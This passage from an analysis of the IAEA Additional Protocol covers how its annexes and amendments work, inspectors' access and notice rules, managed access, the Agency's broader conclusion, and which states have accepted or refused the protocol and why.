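The NPT is harder to change, and its parties have never amended it. Under Article VIII, any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can require a conference to consider it. A majority of all the parties must approve the amendment and then ratify it. Both majorities must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that was on the IAEA's Board when the proposal was circulated, so as many as 35 governments can block an amendment at either stage. An amendment that cleared both stages would still bind only the parties that ratified it, so a reluctant government could stay under the old text, much as it can now decline a protocol.

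An amendment to the Statute can bind states that oppose it, but it is less clear that this would have worked for inspections. The Secretariat had told the Board in 1995 that safeguards agreements were contracts with individual states. An amendment could therefore have settled the Agency's powers and still left governments arguing about what they had accepted in their own agreements.

Members have amended the Statute three times, always to change the membership of the Board, and each amendment took longer than the last to enter into force. The Conference adopted the first in 1961, and it took effect in February 1963. The second took about three years, from 1970 to 1973. The third dates from 1984. The IAEA's *What you need to know about the Amendment to Article VI* gives 1989 as the year it took effect, while *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the negotiations over the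 Board, gives 1990.

On 1 October 1999, two years after the Board approved the model protocol, the Conference adopted two more amendments to the Agency's Statute. One would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43, and the other would let the Agency adopt its budget for two years at a time. Neither is in force, according to the IAEA's list of amendments.

The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) lists 68 acceptances of the Board amendment as of 12 June 2025, when it needed 120. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, has since added Niger, in December 2025, and Senegal, in April 2026, bringing the total to 70, about 50 short of the threshold. The United States, Russia, China and India are not on the list, although American diplomats have defended the 1999 resolution as the proper way to change the Board's composition.

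The threshold also rises as countries join the Agency, because it is two-thirds of the membership. In 2009 the IAEA counted 48 acceptances of the 99 it needed, a gap of 51. By 2025 another 20 members had accepted, but the gap was 52. Since 2017 about one member a year has accepted, and at that rate the amendment would need more than 40 years to reach the threshold even if no more countries joined the Agency.

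The amendment has a second condition, which may be harder to meet. The Board and the Conference must each approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list that assigns every member state to one of eight geographical areas. The areas are diplomatic groups as well as geographical ones, and none has to admit a country that applies. Kazakhstan tried for three decades to join one before the Far East group admitted it after the 2025 Conference. Mayhew counts 12 members that still belong to no area and so cannot be elected to the Board. When he asked officials from several states whether a draft list existed, some said the existence of such a list would be too sensitive to contemplate, and others said there were several.

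An amendment on inspections might have done better than the one to enlarge the Board. Few governments expect to gain much from a bigger Board, and no country's security depends on it, whereas the United States and the European Union would have pushed hard for new inspection powers. But an inspection amendment would also have had determined opponents. Opponents of a larger Board have hardly had to do anything, because a government can oppose the amendment simply by not ratifying it. The amendment allowing two-year budgets is not in force either, though it is hard to see who would object strongly to it.

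A protocol can take effect for one state regardless of how many others join. By the end of 2024, about twice as many states had brought one into force under a comprehensive agreement as had accepted the 1999 Board amendment. But the Agency has no means of binding states that decline a protocol.

### Changing the lists without asking again

Article 16 of the protocol lets the Board revise the lists of activities (Annex I) and exports (Annex II) that states must report. Every state with a protocol must comply with the revised lists within four months, even if it doesn't approve of the changes.

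In the early 1970s, governments refused to let the Board expand their safeguards obligations without their consent. Under paragraph 112 of the model safeguards agreement, if the Board adds a substance to the Statute's definition of nuclear material, the addition applies under a state's agreement only when that state accepts it.

Adding to Annex I can open more places to inspection, because inspectors may ask to visit the places a state declares under it. Australia, Algeria, New Zealand and Austria wanted the list to include plants that extract tritium, a form of hydrogen used in thermonuclear weapons, but Canada, France and Japan insisted on leaving them out. The committee left them out, and the chairman could only encourage states to report such plants voluntarily. If the Board added them now, a government that opposed listing them in 1997 would have four months to start declaring them.

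So the governments in Committee 24 that wanted the General Conference, or each state, to approve every change had good reasons. In July 1996, Belgium also said it could not accept lists that the Board alone could change, and Spain warned that parliaments might dislike decisions by a body on which their country did not always sit.

Belgium itself proposed the compromise in October. A committee of experts, open to every state, would review the lists and advise the Board. Countries without a seat on the Board could then comment before it decided, but not vote. Belgium said it wanted to avoid an "à la carte" protocol, in which each government would pick the updates it liked. Britain, Greece, Nigeria and France supported the idea. Spain and Japan did too, but still wanted the General Conference to confirm each change.

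The objectors lost partly because they never united behind an alternative. Some wanted wider collective control and asked for a vote in the General Conference, while others wanted each state to approve updates for itself, which would have weakened collective control. Germany also pointed out that individual approval would be cumbersome and would leave different states with different lists. The committee had been working for months on a single text for everyone, and a right to refuse updates would have undone that within a few years. Governments did win one small change at the last session, when Germany got the deadline for complying extended from three months to four.

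Two of the middle drafts required a two-thirds majority in the Board as a check. The final text dropped this requirement, which leaves the Board's ordinary rule of a simple majority.

The Board appears never to have used this power. The IAEA's online entry for the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* lists two corrections from 1998 and no later change, and the 2026 edition of the NPT Briefing Book still prints the annexes as part of the text corrected in October 1998. Neither source is conclusive, but it is unlikely that both would miss an amendment that bound well over a hundred states.

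The Board has had candidates to add to Annex II, which reproduces a list that the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, used in the 1990s to control its own sales. The group has revised that list many times since. The Board may have been reluctant to add them because governments that had not yet signed a protocol could have cited a growing list as a reason to stay out. It also usually tries to decide by consensus, which gives a member that objects more influence than the voting rule does.

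### The small quantities protocol

The Agency has had to update another protocol, the "small quantities protocol" of 1974, without such a rule. It suspends most procedures for states with little or no nuclear material. In 2005 the Board decided that this text was a weakness in the safeguards system, because a state that had signed it did not have to send an initial report on its nuclear material, and inspectors could not routinely check that the quantities were small.

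The Board approved a revised small quantities protocol that restored the requirement for an initial report and the Agency's right to inspect, and required states to give notice as soon as they decided to build a nuclear plant. But each existing protocol was an agreement with one state, so the Board could not rewrite it alone. The Agency had to ask each government to accept the new wording, and the two sides could do this through an exchange of letters rather than a new treaty.

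According to the IAEA, 15 states still had the old text at the end of 2024, 19 years later. Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone switched to the new one that year, and Bolivia and Saudi Arabia gave up their small quantities protocols, which brought the suspended procedures into effect.

The Agency puts some pressure on the remaining 15 by refusing to draw any safeguards conclusion about them, which leaves them out of its annual findings that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. That may not matter much to a country with no nuclear industry. These governments are not breaking any rule by keeping the old text, because the Board's 2005 decision changed what the Agency would offer new applicants but did not change protocols already in force.

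## What the protocol lets inspectors ask for and visit

The protocol calls the visits it allows "complementary access" and keeps them legally separate from inspections under the older agreement. Inspectors can ask to see any building on a nuclear site like Iraq's Tuwaitha without suspecting anything. To visit a private workshop or an unlisted warehouse, they need a specific question to settle.

### The expanded declaration

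The older agreement covers nuclear material, so a government could train scientists and make enrichment machinery without reporting either. Under Article 2 of the protocol, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, inspectors can ask about the industry around the material.

The government has to report research on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium, running reactors and reprocessing used fuel, even if the research uses no nuclear material. This applies to any such work that the government funds, specifically authorises or controls, or that anyone does on its behalf, wherever the work takes place. The government does not have to report basic science or research on medical, agricultural and industrial uses of radioactive isotopes.

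The government supplies a map of each nuclear site and a general description of every building on it, including the building's contents if they aren't obvious from its use. The government draws the site boundary, but must include hot cells, waste stores and other installations that serve the plant. Under these rules, Iraq would have had to describe the large part of Tuwaitha that inspectors never saw.

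The government must also report the scale of operations at each place that carries out any of 15 listed activities, such as making centrifuge rotor tubes, assembling electromagnetic separators like Iraq's calutrons, or building hot cells. Earlier drafts would have required figures for annual production and capacity. Brazil considered those figures sensitive, and Belgium expected firms to be reluctant to release them. The United States wanted the Agency to be able to spot a large gap between a factory's capacity and its reported production, while Germany thought order-of-magnitude estimates would be enough. The committee settled on "scale of operations", and Rosenthal and colleagues found no discussion of what the phrase meant.

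The declaration also covers the earliest stages of the supply chain, which routine checks under the safeguards agreement leave out. The government lists its uranium mines and ore-processing plants and their capacity, and it reports any place that holds more than ten tonnes of uranium not yet pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. The natural uranium that Iraq never reported was nearly 40 times that amount. The government does not have to keep detailed accounts of the impure uranium.

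A government must report every export of the equipment listed in Annex II, but it only has to confirm an import when the Agency asks. A purchase from a country without a protocol can therefore stay out of the Agency's records unless the seller reports it voluntarily. The Secretariat had wanted governments to report all imports, as well as any export licences they refused.

Article 3 sets the timetable. After the first declaration, the government sends most updates by 15 May each year, even if only to report that nothing has changed. It reports equipment exports every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end, and it has 60 days to confirm an import. The Agency may ask it to clarify anything in the declaration. The government must also supply its general ten-year plans for the nuclear fuel cycle once the relevant authorities approve them.

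### Reasons for a visit

The Secretariat's drafts listed the places inspectors could go but, for most of them, did not say what would justify a visit. This alarmed many governments because the list included premises that no nuclear regulator had ever dealt with. Japan, Brazil and Egypt wanted visits only when there was a question or inconsistency to resolve, and Brazil wanted the inconsistency to be "significant". Australia, Sweden and Greece thought this restriction would defeat the purpose. The United States argued that inspectors needed largely unrestricted access on nuclear sites, to be sure nobody was using the buildings for secret work, and also had to be able to deal with undeclared sites.

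In January 1997 Germany proposed a compromise that became the basis of Article 4. The Agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" the declaration, but it may visit locations for purposes the article sets for each type.

| Place | Accepted reason for a visit | If the state cannot provide access |
|---|---|---|
| Any place on a nuclear site; declared mines, ore stocks and certain other declared material and waste | To make sure, on a selective basis, that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity | The protocol offers no alternative to access |
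| Decommissioned plants | To confirm that the plant is out of use | The protocol offers no alternative to access |
| Declared workshops, and declared research without nuclear material | To resolve a question or inconsistency | It must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency by other means |
| Anywhere else in the country | To resolve a question or inconsistency, starting with environmental samples | It must make every reasonable effort, at adjacent places or by other means |

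The words "mechanistically" and "systematically" came from a complaint by some governments, perhaps most, that older inspections were sometimes rote checks of nuclear accounts, done whether or not they were useful. Nobody defined either word, and some delegates did not see the difference between them. In practice, the Agency has to choose which declared buildings to visit instead of visiting them all. Germany suggested choosing by random sampling, but the United States objected that a random choice is not a selective one. The final text doesn't specify a method of selection, which leaves the choice to the Secretariat.

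The Secretariat gave up little by accepting this. It had already told governments that it did not intend to check everything, and most of the new information was descriptive and could not be balanced like accounts. A government that believes inspectors are visiting too often can complain to the Board, which controls the Secretariat's budget and can give the Director General orders.

The rule for workshops and undeclared places restricts inspectors much more, so it matters who decides whether there is a question. Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that the Secretariat decides, after consulting the state as far as practical. The committee did not accept the word "significant", which Brazil had proposed, because governments could have used it to contest every request. Some states also tried unsuccessfully to remove "completeness" from the text. Removing it would have prevented inspectors from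 asking what a declaration had left out.

In 1996 South Korea proposed letting inspectors take samples at undeclared places only to resolve questions arising from the state's own information and earlier visits. This would have repeated the problem in Iraq, where the government's reports matched what inspectors found on their visits. The Secretariat objected that the proposal would exclude public sources, and no other government supported it. A press report or another government's satellite image can therefore give inspectors a reason to visit.

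When the Agency has a question, it must give the state a chance to explain before asking to visit, unless it believes the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. In either case, it may not draw a conclusion until the state has had that chance.

### How much warning a state gets

The Agency must normally give at least 24 hours' written notice, stating its reasons and planned activities. If inspectors are already on a nuclear site for an inspection or a design check, they can ask to see another place there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Visits take place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and state officials may accompany the inspectors as long as this causes no delay.

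These periods are short compared with those in the older agreement, which requires a week's notice of most routine inspections but allows the Agency to make some of them unannounced. The Secretariat had first proposed no notice for visits during an inspection. It argued that it would be unreasonable to make an inspector in a control room wait 24 hours to find out what was behind a door. Algeria wanted at least 36 hours' notice for every visit, and Egypt wanted at least 48. In the field trials of the 1990s, inspectors got into other places on a site within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases, though the countries concerned had volunteered.

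Japan accepted notice of less than two hours on the understanding that it was for a "hot pursuit" or a clear danger like the one in Iraq. The Secretariat thought "hot pursuit" too dramatic and also wanted to cover cases where an inspector simply saw something puzzling. The protocol does not define the "exceptional circumstances" that permit such short notice, and the Agency alone decides when they exist.

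A day is still long enough to move equipment out of a warehouse. Inspectors rely on environmental sampling partly because traces of uranium can remain in a building after the equipment has gone.

### What inspectors may do when they arrive

Article 6 lists what inspectors may do at each type of location. On a nuclear site they may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and apply seals. At mines and ore stocks they may also count and measure the material and check records of where it came from. At a declared workshop or laboratory they may examine production and shipping records relevant to safeguards.

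At a location the state has not declared, inspectors start by taking samples. They can look around and use radiation detectors only if the results don't answer the question that prompted the visit, so they may have to return for that.

Governments disagreed about who should approve techniques that did not exist yet. The safeguards agreement already allowed "other objective methods" that had proved technically feasible, and the Secretariat wanted the same freedom in the protocol. Algeria, Belgium, Egypt and several others wanted each state to agree to any new technique. Germany objected that inspectors would then have different tools in different countries. Under the final text, the Board must agree to a new technique, and the Agency must consult the state but does not need its consent. Germany explained that "agreed" meant the Board had reviewed a technique without objection, and nobody disputed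 this. At undeclared places, though, inspectors need the state's agreement to use any method the article doesn't list.

The committee treated wide-area sampling separately, as a future technique. It means collecting air, water, soil or vegetation at a set of locations to look for signs of secret nuclear work across a whole region. Mexico called the proposal excessive, and China said nobody had shown that the method worked. European governments doubted its value where borders were close and rivers ran through several countries with different nuclear industries. Germany again found a compromise, which became Article 9. Under it, states accept the principle, but the Agency may not ask for access until the Board has approved the technique and its procedures and the Agency has consulted the state. Belgium questioned whether a binding text should contain provisions whose full implications nobody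 knew. The Secretariat replied that including them would avoid the need to amend the protocol if the technology improved. By 2002 nobody had brought procedures for wide-area sampling before the Board, according to the US State Department's analysis of the American protocol, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002).

### Protecting secrets

Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access, arrangements that hide certain information from inspectors during a visit. It may do so to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for making weapons, to meet safety or security requirements at the plant, or to protect commercial secrets. Germany pressed for the first reason because it had long worked with Britain, the Netherlands and the United States to keep centrifuge designs classified.

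Governments also proposed adding national security and classified information to the list. The Netherlands warned that a state could label whatever it wanted as classified, and the committee left both out. A state with a comprehensive agreement therefore cannot refuse a visit merely by saying a building is military. The United States, as a nuclear-weapon state, has a protocol that lets it exclude activities of direct national security significance.

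Under the American arrangements for managed access, staff may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers before inspectors come in. In exceptional cases, only individual inspectors may enter part of the building.

The state decides which information is commercially sensitive, but managed access arrangements must allow inspectors to do what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activity. Greece wanted the text to specify that the Agency decides what is necessary. The chairman saw no need for this because everyone already understood it that way, and the wording didn't change. The protocol also doesn't specify how the two sides would agree on these arrangements when inspectors have given only two hours' notice. A state can reduce the problem by listing in its declaration the places where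 it may want managed access, but it doesn't have to.

### Private firms and "every reasonable effort"

Germany told the Board in December 1995 that private firms were a problem because many separate bodies in industry and science planned and paid for nuclear-related work, most of which did not have to be registered or licensed. Germany and others also argued that ordinary workplace safety rules would not always allow officials to demand the information or let inspectors in.

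The committee would not let a state use its own law as an excuse, but it weakened the state's duties where private activity was involved. A government must report its own research and all listed manufacturing, including by private firms. It need only make "every reasonable effort" to report private research on enrichment, reprocessing and certain nuclear waste, or private activities the Agency has asked about near a nuclear site. It doesn't have to report private research on reactor design or fuel fabrication if no nuclear material is involved.

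The same phrase qualifies access to workshops, to research laboratories without nuclear material and to undeclared places. The Secretariat had suggested borrowing this approach from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows a state that gives less than full access to offer alternatives. The original worry was about private property, but the phrase also covers the state's own laboratories. A government that funds enrichment research without nuclear material must declare the laboratory, but it can still claim to be unable to admit inspectors.

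Mexico objected that the phrase was imprecise and could create loopholes. Britain and the chairman replied that it was a serious obligation, and several delegations thought it carried considerable legal weight. Their reading is plausible, since a government is excused only if it is "unable" to provide access, which would be hard to claim if its officials have the power to enter a factory. But the government is the first to judge whether it is unable, and the protocol does not list the "other means" it must then offer. To show a breach, the Agency would have to prove that the government could have tried harder, which is much more difficult than proving that it refused access.

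Parliaments can close most of this gap by giving officials the power to enter private premises. If a government prefers not to have that power, the Agency has no comparable way to close the gap.

### One workshop, from declaration to result

Suppose a private engineering firm makes rotor tubes, the thin-walled cylinders that spin inside gas centrifuges. The firm has never held uranium, so its government had nothing to report about it under the safeguards agreement. The protocol lists making rotor tubes as an activity that governments must declare, so the government has to declare the workshop within 180 days. The government reports that the workshop makes about 1,000 tubes a year.

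Analysts at the Agency compare this with the rest of the declaration. The country's only enrichment plant needs about 200 replacement tubes a year, and the government has reported no exports. That leaves 800 tubes a year unexplained, so the Agency asks the government what happens to them. The government answers that the firm scraps many of its tubes and keeps the rest in stock.

If the Agency is not satisfied, it can ask to visit the workshop, giving at least 24 hours' notice. Suppose the government has the legal power to admit the inspectors. The owner wants to hide the settings of the machine that shapes the tubes, and the government asks for managed access because the settings would help anyone trying to build a centrifuge. Staff cover the control panel, but the inspectors can still look at the stock and examine the shipping records, which show regular deliveries to a warehouse that is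 not in the declaration.

The inspectors also wipe some surfaces for samples, but finding no enriched uranium would prove little, because a workshop that handles only new metal should have none whether or not its customers are honest. Finding some would be more serious, because it could mean that somebody had brought back tubes from a centrifuge that had already run. The uranium could also have come in on second-hand machinery, so the Agency would have to ask further questions before drawing a conclusion.

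The warehouse is now the more important place. Because the state never declared it, the inspectors must start by taking samples there. If anyone has used the building to enrich uranium, the samples may reveal it. If it contains only new centrifuges that nobody has switched on, the samples will probably be clean. Clean samples would not explain the deliveries, so the inspectors could then look around the building.

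The Agency must tell the government about its activities within 60 days of carrying them out. If it had raised a question with the government, it must report the results within 30 days of establishing them.

The example assumes that the government lets the inspectors into the workshop. If it said it could not, it might offer copies of the shipping records or allow samples from the street. Street samples would be almost useless because the firm has never used uranium, and the owner could have altered the records. The duty to make "every reasonable effort" is therefore weakest for the machine shops that the protocol newly brought to the Agency's attention. Even so, the Agency now knows about the firm and can ask about it, which it could not have done before the protocol.

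### South Korea's disclosure

The best-known evidence that a protocol can expose hidden nuclear work comes from South Korea. Its protocol entered into force on 19 February 2004, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, so its first declaration was due by 17 August. That month the government told the Agency that scientists at a state nuclear research institute had used lasers to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. In November the Board expressed serious concern about the failure to report such work but did not refer the case to the Security Council.

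The scientists had used nuclear material, so South Korea should already have reported the experiments under its comprehensive safeguards agreement. The protocol also required officials to describe state-funded enrichment research and every building on the institute's site, and it allowed inspectors to visit those buildings and take samples. When the government prepared its first declaration, it had to decide whether to admit the experiments or risk inspectors finding them later.

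The timing is good evidence that the protocol mattered, but it doesn't show that it would expose a large programme a government was determined to hide. The experiments were small and in the past, and the government reported them itself. It could have admitted them for other reasons, though it would be a considerable coincidence if the admission were unrelated to the declaration due that month.

### How the Agency reaches a broader conclusion

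No single visit can show that a whole country has no secret nuclear work. During the negotiations, Germany said it was impossible in practice to determine the absence of something. The Secretariat answered that it could determine absence at a particular place but did not claim to do so for an entire state. For a whole state, it relies on a judgement it calls the broader conclusion.

The Agency's staff first evaluate everything they know about the country's nuclear activities, including its declarations, inspection results and information from other sources. They make whatever visits under the protocol they think necessary and follow up every anomaly, question and inconsistency. If they finish this work and find no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, the Secretariat concludes that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. Otherwise, it can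 conclude only that the declared material remained in peaceful activities.

Rosenthal and colleagues report that in 2007 the Agency had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol in force with 82 states. It reached the broader conclusion for 47 of them and was still evaluating the other 35, so accepting a protocol is not enough for a state to get the broader conclusion. Because an unresolved question can hold up the conclusion, governments have some reason to answer awkward questions even where the duty to admit inspectors is weak.

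The conclusion is only as reliable as the information behind it. The State Department argued that wider declarations make the early stages of a weapons programme harder to conceal, because the Agency can compare them with what it learns from other states. That seems right, but if a government files a consistent set of false declarations and nobody outside the programme knows about the work, the staff will have nothing to follow up.

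### What the protocol still does not allow

The protocol covers the production of nuclear material much better than the design of weapons. Its definition of research is limited to the nuclear fuel cycle, so a laboratory that tests explosives for an implosion bomb has nothing to declare if it uses no nuclear material. Inspectors could ask to visit a place like Iraq's Al Atheer to resolve a question, but they would have to start by taking environmental samples, which are meant for detecting nuclear material and would probably contain none.

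The committee left beryllium and boron-10, as well as tritium, off the list of products whose manufacture a state must report. All three have other uses, but the Secretariat had argued that making them could be a sign of nuclear work elsewhere in the country.

Article 6 does not list interviews with scientists among the activities open to inspectors. Inspectors may ask questions while they look around, but the protocol gives them no right to speak to a named engineer or to meet anyone without an official present. They also cannot search a private workshop unannounced, because the protocol does not shorten the notice period for places outside a nuclear site, even when inspectors suspect that somebody is about to empty one.

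Inspectors cannot force entry to any site. If a government refuses a visit that the protocol requires, the Agency has to use the procedures in the older safeguards agreement, which failed to get inspectors into the two sites at Yongbyon.

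## Which states accepted the protocol and which refused

Inspectors have these powers only where a government has accepted them. On 23 September 1997, four months after approving the model, the Board approved protocols for Australia, Armenia, Georgia, the Philippines and Uruguay. Australia signed the same day, and its protocol took effect on 12 December. The Philippines signed a week later but took more than twelve years to bring its protocol into force.

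At the end of 2024, 143 states had a protocol in force, including 137 with comprehensive agreements, the five nuclear-weapon states, and India. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had brought the total to 144 by 30 June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Another 47 states had a safeguards agreement but no protocol. The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, still gave the total as 144 in *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), which it updated in September 2026.

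### Fast until 2011, slow since

The IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* gives the date on which each protocol took effect. Counted by year, the dates look like this:

| Period | Protocols taking effect, year by year | Total at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–2003 | 1, 4, 3, 3, 5, 3, 9 | 28 |
| 2004 | 23 | 51 |
| 2005–2011 | 8, 8, 11, 5, 8, 11, 10 | 112 |
| 2012–2017 | 5, 3, 2, 3, 2, 4 | 131 |
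| 2018–2024 | 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 2, 1 | 143 |

The IAEA's dates are slightly misleading for 14 countries. For the thirteen that joined the EU in or after 2004, the IAEA gives the day they joined the EU's protocol, although most already had one of their own. The fourteenth, the United Kingdom, needed a new protocol when it left the EU's arrangements in 2020. Without these 14, about seven states a year joined between 2005 and 2011, and about two a year after that.

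The EU also explains the jump in 2004. Its 13 non-nuclear-weapon members shared one safeguards agreement, to which Euratom was also a party, so they concluded one joint protocol. It could take effect only when all of them had finished their own procedures, which took from September 1998 to 30 April 2004. France and Britain brought their separate protocols into force on the same day, one day before ten more countries joined the EU.

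Countries with large nuclear industries had a practical reason to accept the protocol, because the Agency can inspect a country's less sensitive plants less often once it has reached the broader conclusion for that country. Japan's protocol took effect in 1999 and Canada's in 2000.

Of the 65 non-nuclear-weapon states with nuclear facilities, 55 have accepted the protocol, according to *Nuclear Safeguards Must Be Strengthened, Not Compromised* (2026) by John Carlson, who used to run Australia's safeguards office. That leaves ten to recruit. Between May 2010 and the end of 2024, the Board approved protocols for 17 countries that had never had one, including Bosnia and Herzegovina, Myanmar, Ethiopia and Nauru. None of the 17 has a nuclear power plant.

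The Agency's own campaign has also shifted toward states with little nuclear activity. Under a plan dating from a 2000 General Conference resolution, the Director General is supposed to concentrate on states with substantial nuclear activities. In the year to June 2025, besides talking to diplomats in Geneva, New York and Vienna, the Agency visited Sierra Leone and took part in events for Brunei, Guinea, Micronesia and the Solomon Islands, probably because these were the governments willing to talk.

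At the end of 2024, twelve states had signed a protocol but not brought it into force. Belarus, Malaysia and Tunisia were among them, having all signed in 2005. Belarus has since started up a nuclear power plant. Delay doesn't always mean that a state opposes the protocol. Timor-Leste, which has no nuclear industry to protect, took almost 15 years to bring its protocol into force.

The broader conclusion has not become more common among states with an Additional Protocol. The IAEA reached it for 47 of 82 states in 2007 and for 75 of 137 in 2024, slightly more than half in both years. Morocco received it for the first time in 2024, 13 years after its protocol took effect. For 31 of the 45 states with a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol, the IAEA could confirm only that their declared material had stayed in peaceful use. It drew no conclusion about the other 14, which still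 had the old small quantities protocol.

### What the nuclear-weapon states offered in 1997

Non-nuclear-weapon states had worried since the 1960s that inspections would burden their companies and spare competitors in the countries allowed to have nuclear weapons. In December 1967 President Johnson responded by offering to open American civilian nuclear plants to the Agency, which led to the voluntary offer agreements. The worry returned in the 1990s because the protocol covers private workshops and laboratories as well as nuclear plants. Germany, Japan and others asked for "parallelism", meaning that the five nuclear-weapon states should take on new duties too.

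Much of the protocol serves little purpose in those five countries. The Agency doesn't need to check Russia for undeclared plutonium, for example, because Russia may lawfully have plutonium in warheads. But the five also sell nuclear equipment to other countries and do research with them, and their reports on this can help the Agency find secret work elsewhere. If France reports selling equipment for a hot cell, the Agency can look for the hot cell in the buyer's declaration.

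The foreword to the model protocol therefore lets each nuclear-weapon state choose measures that would help non-proliferation or make safeguards more efficient. At the Board's May 1997 session, each of the five announced which measures it was prepared to take, and their protocols differ a great deal.

| State | In force | Information | Complementary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | March 2002 | Nuclear cooperation with non-nuclear-weapon states, and exports to them | None |
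| France | April 2004 | Mainly work done with, or relevant to, non-nuclear-weapon states, and exports | Yes, for limited purposes |
| United Kingdom | April 2004; replaced December 2020 | Similar to France | Yes, for limited purposes |
| Russia | October 2007 | Similar to China | None |
| United States | January 2009 | Everything in the model, except where national security is directly involved | Yes, with the same exception |

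The American protocol is by far the broadest, and reads almost like one for a country without nuclear weapons. But Washington decides what has direct national security significance, and the Agency cannot appeal. The American protocol also took the longest of the five to enter into force. The government signed it in June 1998, the Senate consented in March 2004, and Congress passed the implementing law only in December 2006, in the same act that opened the way to nuclear trade with India. By the time the protocol took effect, more than 80 other states had one.

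Parallelism, the promise that the five nuclear-weapon states would accept protocols too, helped governments agree on the text, because Germany and Japan could tell their industries that American and French firms would also have to file reports. Japan, Canada and Australia all brought protocols into force before any of the five did. China was the first of the five to do so, with one of the two narrowest texts. The five countries' export reports are useful, but the promise did not address some governments' complaints about disarmament.

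### India's reduced protocol

In July 2005 India, which has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT, promised the United States to separate its civilian and military nuclear plants, put the civilian ones under safeguards and adhere to an Additional Protocol for them. In return, the United States worked to end the restrictions on selling India nuclear technology, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group lifted in September 2008. The IAEA Board approved India's protocol in March 2009, and it took effect in July 2014.

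Under its additional protocol, India reports exports of the listed nuclear equipment and accepts some administrative rules, such as those on inspectors' visas. It does not have to describe its research, its mines or the buildings on its nuclear sites, and inspectors get no complementary access. The Arms Control Association notes that critics call India's protocol a weak version of the Model Additional Protocol.

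A full protocol would have been odd in India, since the country has military plants outside safeguards and the IAEA could never conclude that all of India's nuclear material is in peaceful use. Export reports are the part of the Model Additional Protocol that still makes sense there. But India had already received the trade it wanted when it negotiated its protocol. Pakistan and Israel have no protocol.

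### The states that refuse

Brazil links its refusal to disarmament. In its 2008 National Defence Strategy, the government wrote that it would accept no additions to the NPT that widened the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarming. Brazilian officials point out that their constitution allows only peaceful nuclear activity, and that Brazil and Argentina have checked each other's nuclear material since the early 1990s through a joint agency, ABACC. Brazil also has commercial and military reasons to refuse. It enriches uranium with centrifuges of its own design, which it hid behind panels during a dispute with the Agency in 2004, and its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine.

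Argentina has been less outspoken, and its position is hard to separate from Brazil's. The two countries share one safeguards agreement with ABACC and the Agency, so adding a protocol to it would need both governments' agreement, and either can keep the other out by refusing. In Europe, by contrast, a shared agreement brought 13 states in on one day.

Egypt objects to the protocol because of Israel, which has a reactor at Dimona that the Agency does not inspect. Egyptian diplomats have long argued that their country should not take on more duties while Israel has so few. At the General Conference in September 2026, Egypt again proposed a resolution on the subject, and the Conference adopted it, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026). Egypt wants safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the region "without exception".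 Accepting a protocol would not make Egypt less safe from Israel, but Egypt would give up one of the few things it can withhold.

Syria under Bashar al-Assad also cited Israel as a reason to refuse. In 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in the Syrian desert, and the Agency concluded in 2011 that it was very likely an undeclared reactor. That June the Board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement, reported it to the Security Council and called on Syria to bring a protocol into force. The Council took no action and Syria never signed, so even a state found in breach could keep refusing. Carlson still counted Syria among the holdouts in August 2026, after Assad's fall.

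Saudi Arabia defends its refusal mostly by citing its rights. It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and its government sees no reason to accept the limits of the Additional Protocol, which the NPT does not mention. Since it gave up its small quantities protocol in 2024, it can say that it now accepts everything the NPT requires. Its crown prince has also said repeatedly that the kingdom does not want a nuclear weapon but would build one if Iran did.

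Carlson thinks there is "no legitimate reason" to decline, and that a demand for weaker safeguards suggests a wish to keep nuclear options open. That worry is fair for Saudi Arabia, given what its crown prince has said. It is less apt for Brazil, which lets Argentine inspectors into its enrichment plants and has given the same reasons for declining for years. But a government with something to hide could give those reasons too, and the protocol would help the Agency find out whether it was hiding anything.

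### Optional or already owed

Article III of the NPT requires a state's safeguards agreement to follow the IAEA's Statute and "the Agency's safeguards system". Some governments and lawyers argue that this phrase refers to the system as it develops, so a state that joined in 1970 did not agree only to the inspection methods in use that year. On their reading, the system since 1997 has consisted of a comprehensive agreement and a protocol together. They add that Article III exists to verify that states are not making nuclear weapons, which the Agency cannot do properly if it sees only declared material.

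Those who call the protocol optional cite the same article. It requires an agreement "to be negotiated and concluded" with the Agency, and a state with a comprehensive agreement has done that. The protocol's history supports them, since the Agency's staff told governments in the 1990s that the protocol needed their consent. At their 2010 review conference, the parties to the NPT agreed by consensus that concluding a protocol is each state's sovereign decision, and that a protocol becomes a legal obligation only once in force.

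Carlson calls the protocol "the NPT safeguards standard" and notes that more than three-quarters of the parties have accepted it. The Arms Control Association supports the protocol just as strongly, but says the NPT does not legally require it and calls it accepted best practice.

The Association's view is legally stronger. Under the Vienna Convention, the parties' conduct after concluding a treaty can affect its meaning only if it shows that they agree on the interpretation. Several parties have openly refused the protocol and explained why. Brazil's objection, repeated for years, is evidence that the parties do not agree, even though a large majority can make refusal embarrassing. The Board also hasn't found any state in breach solely for lacking a protocol.

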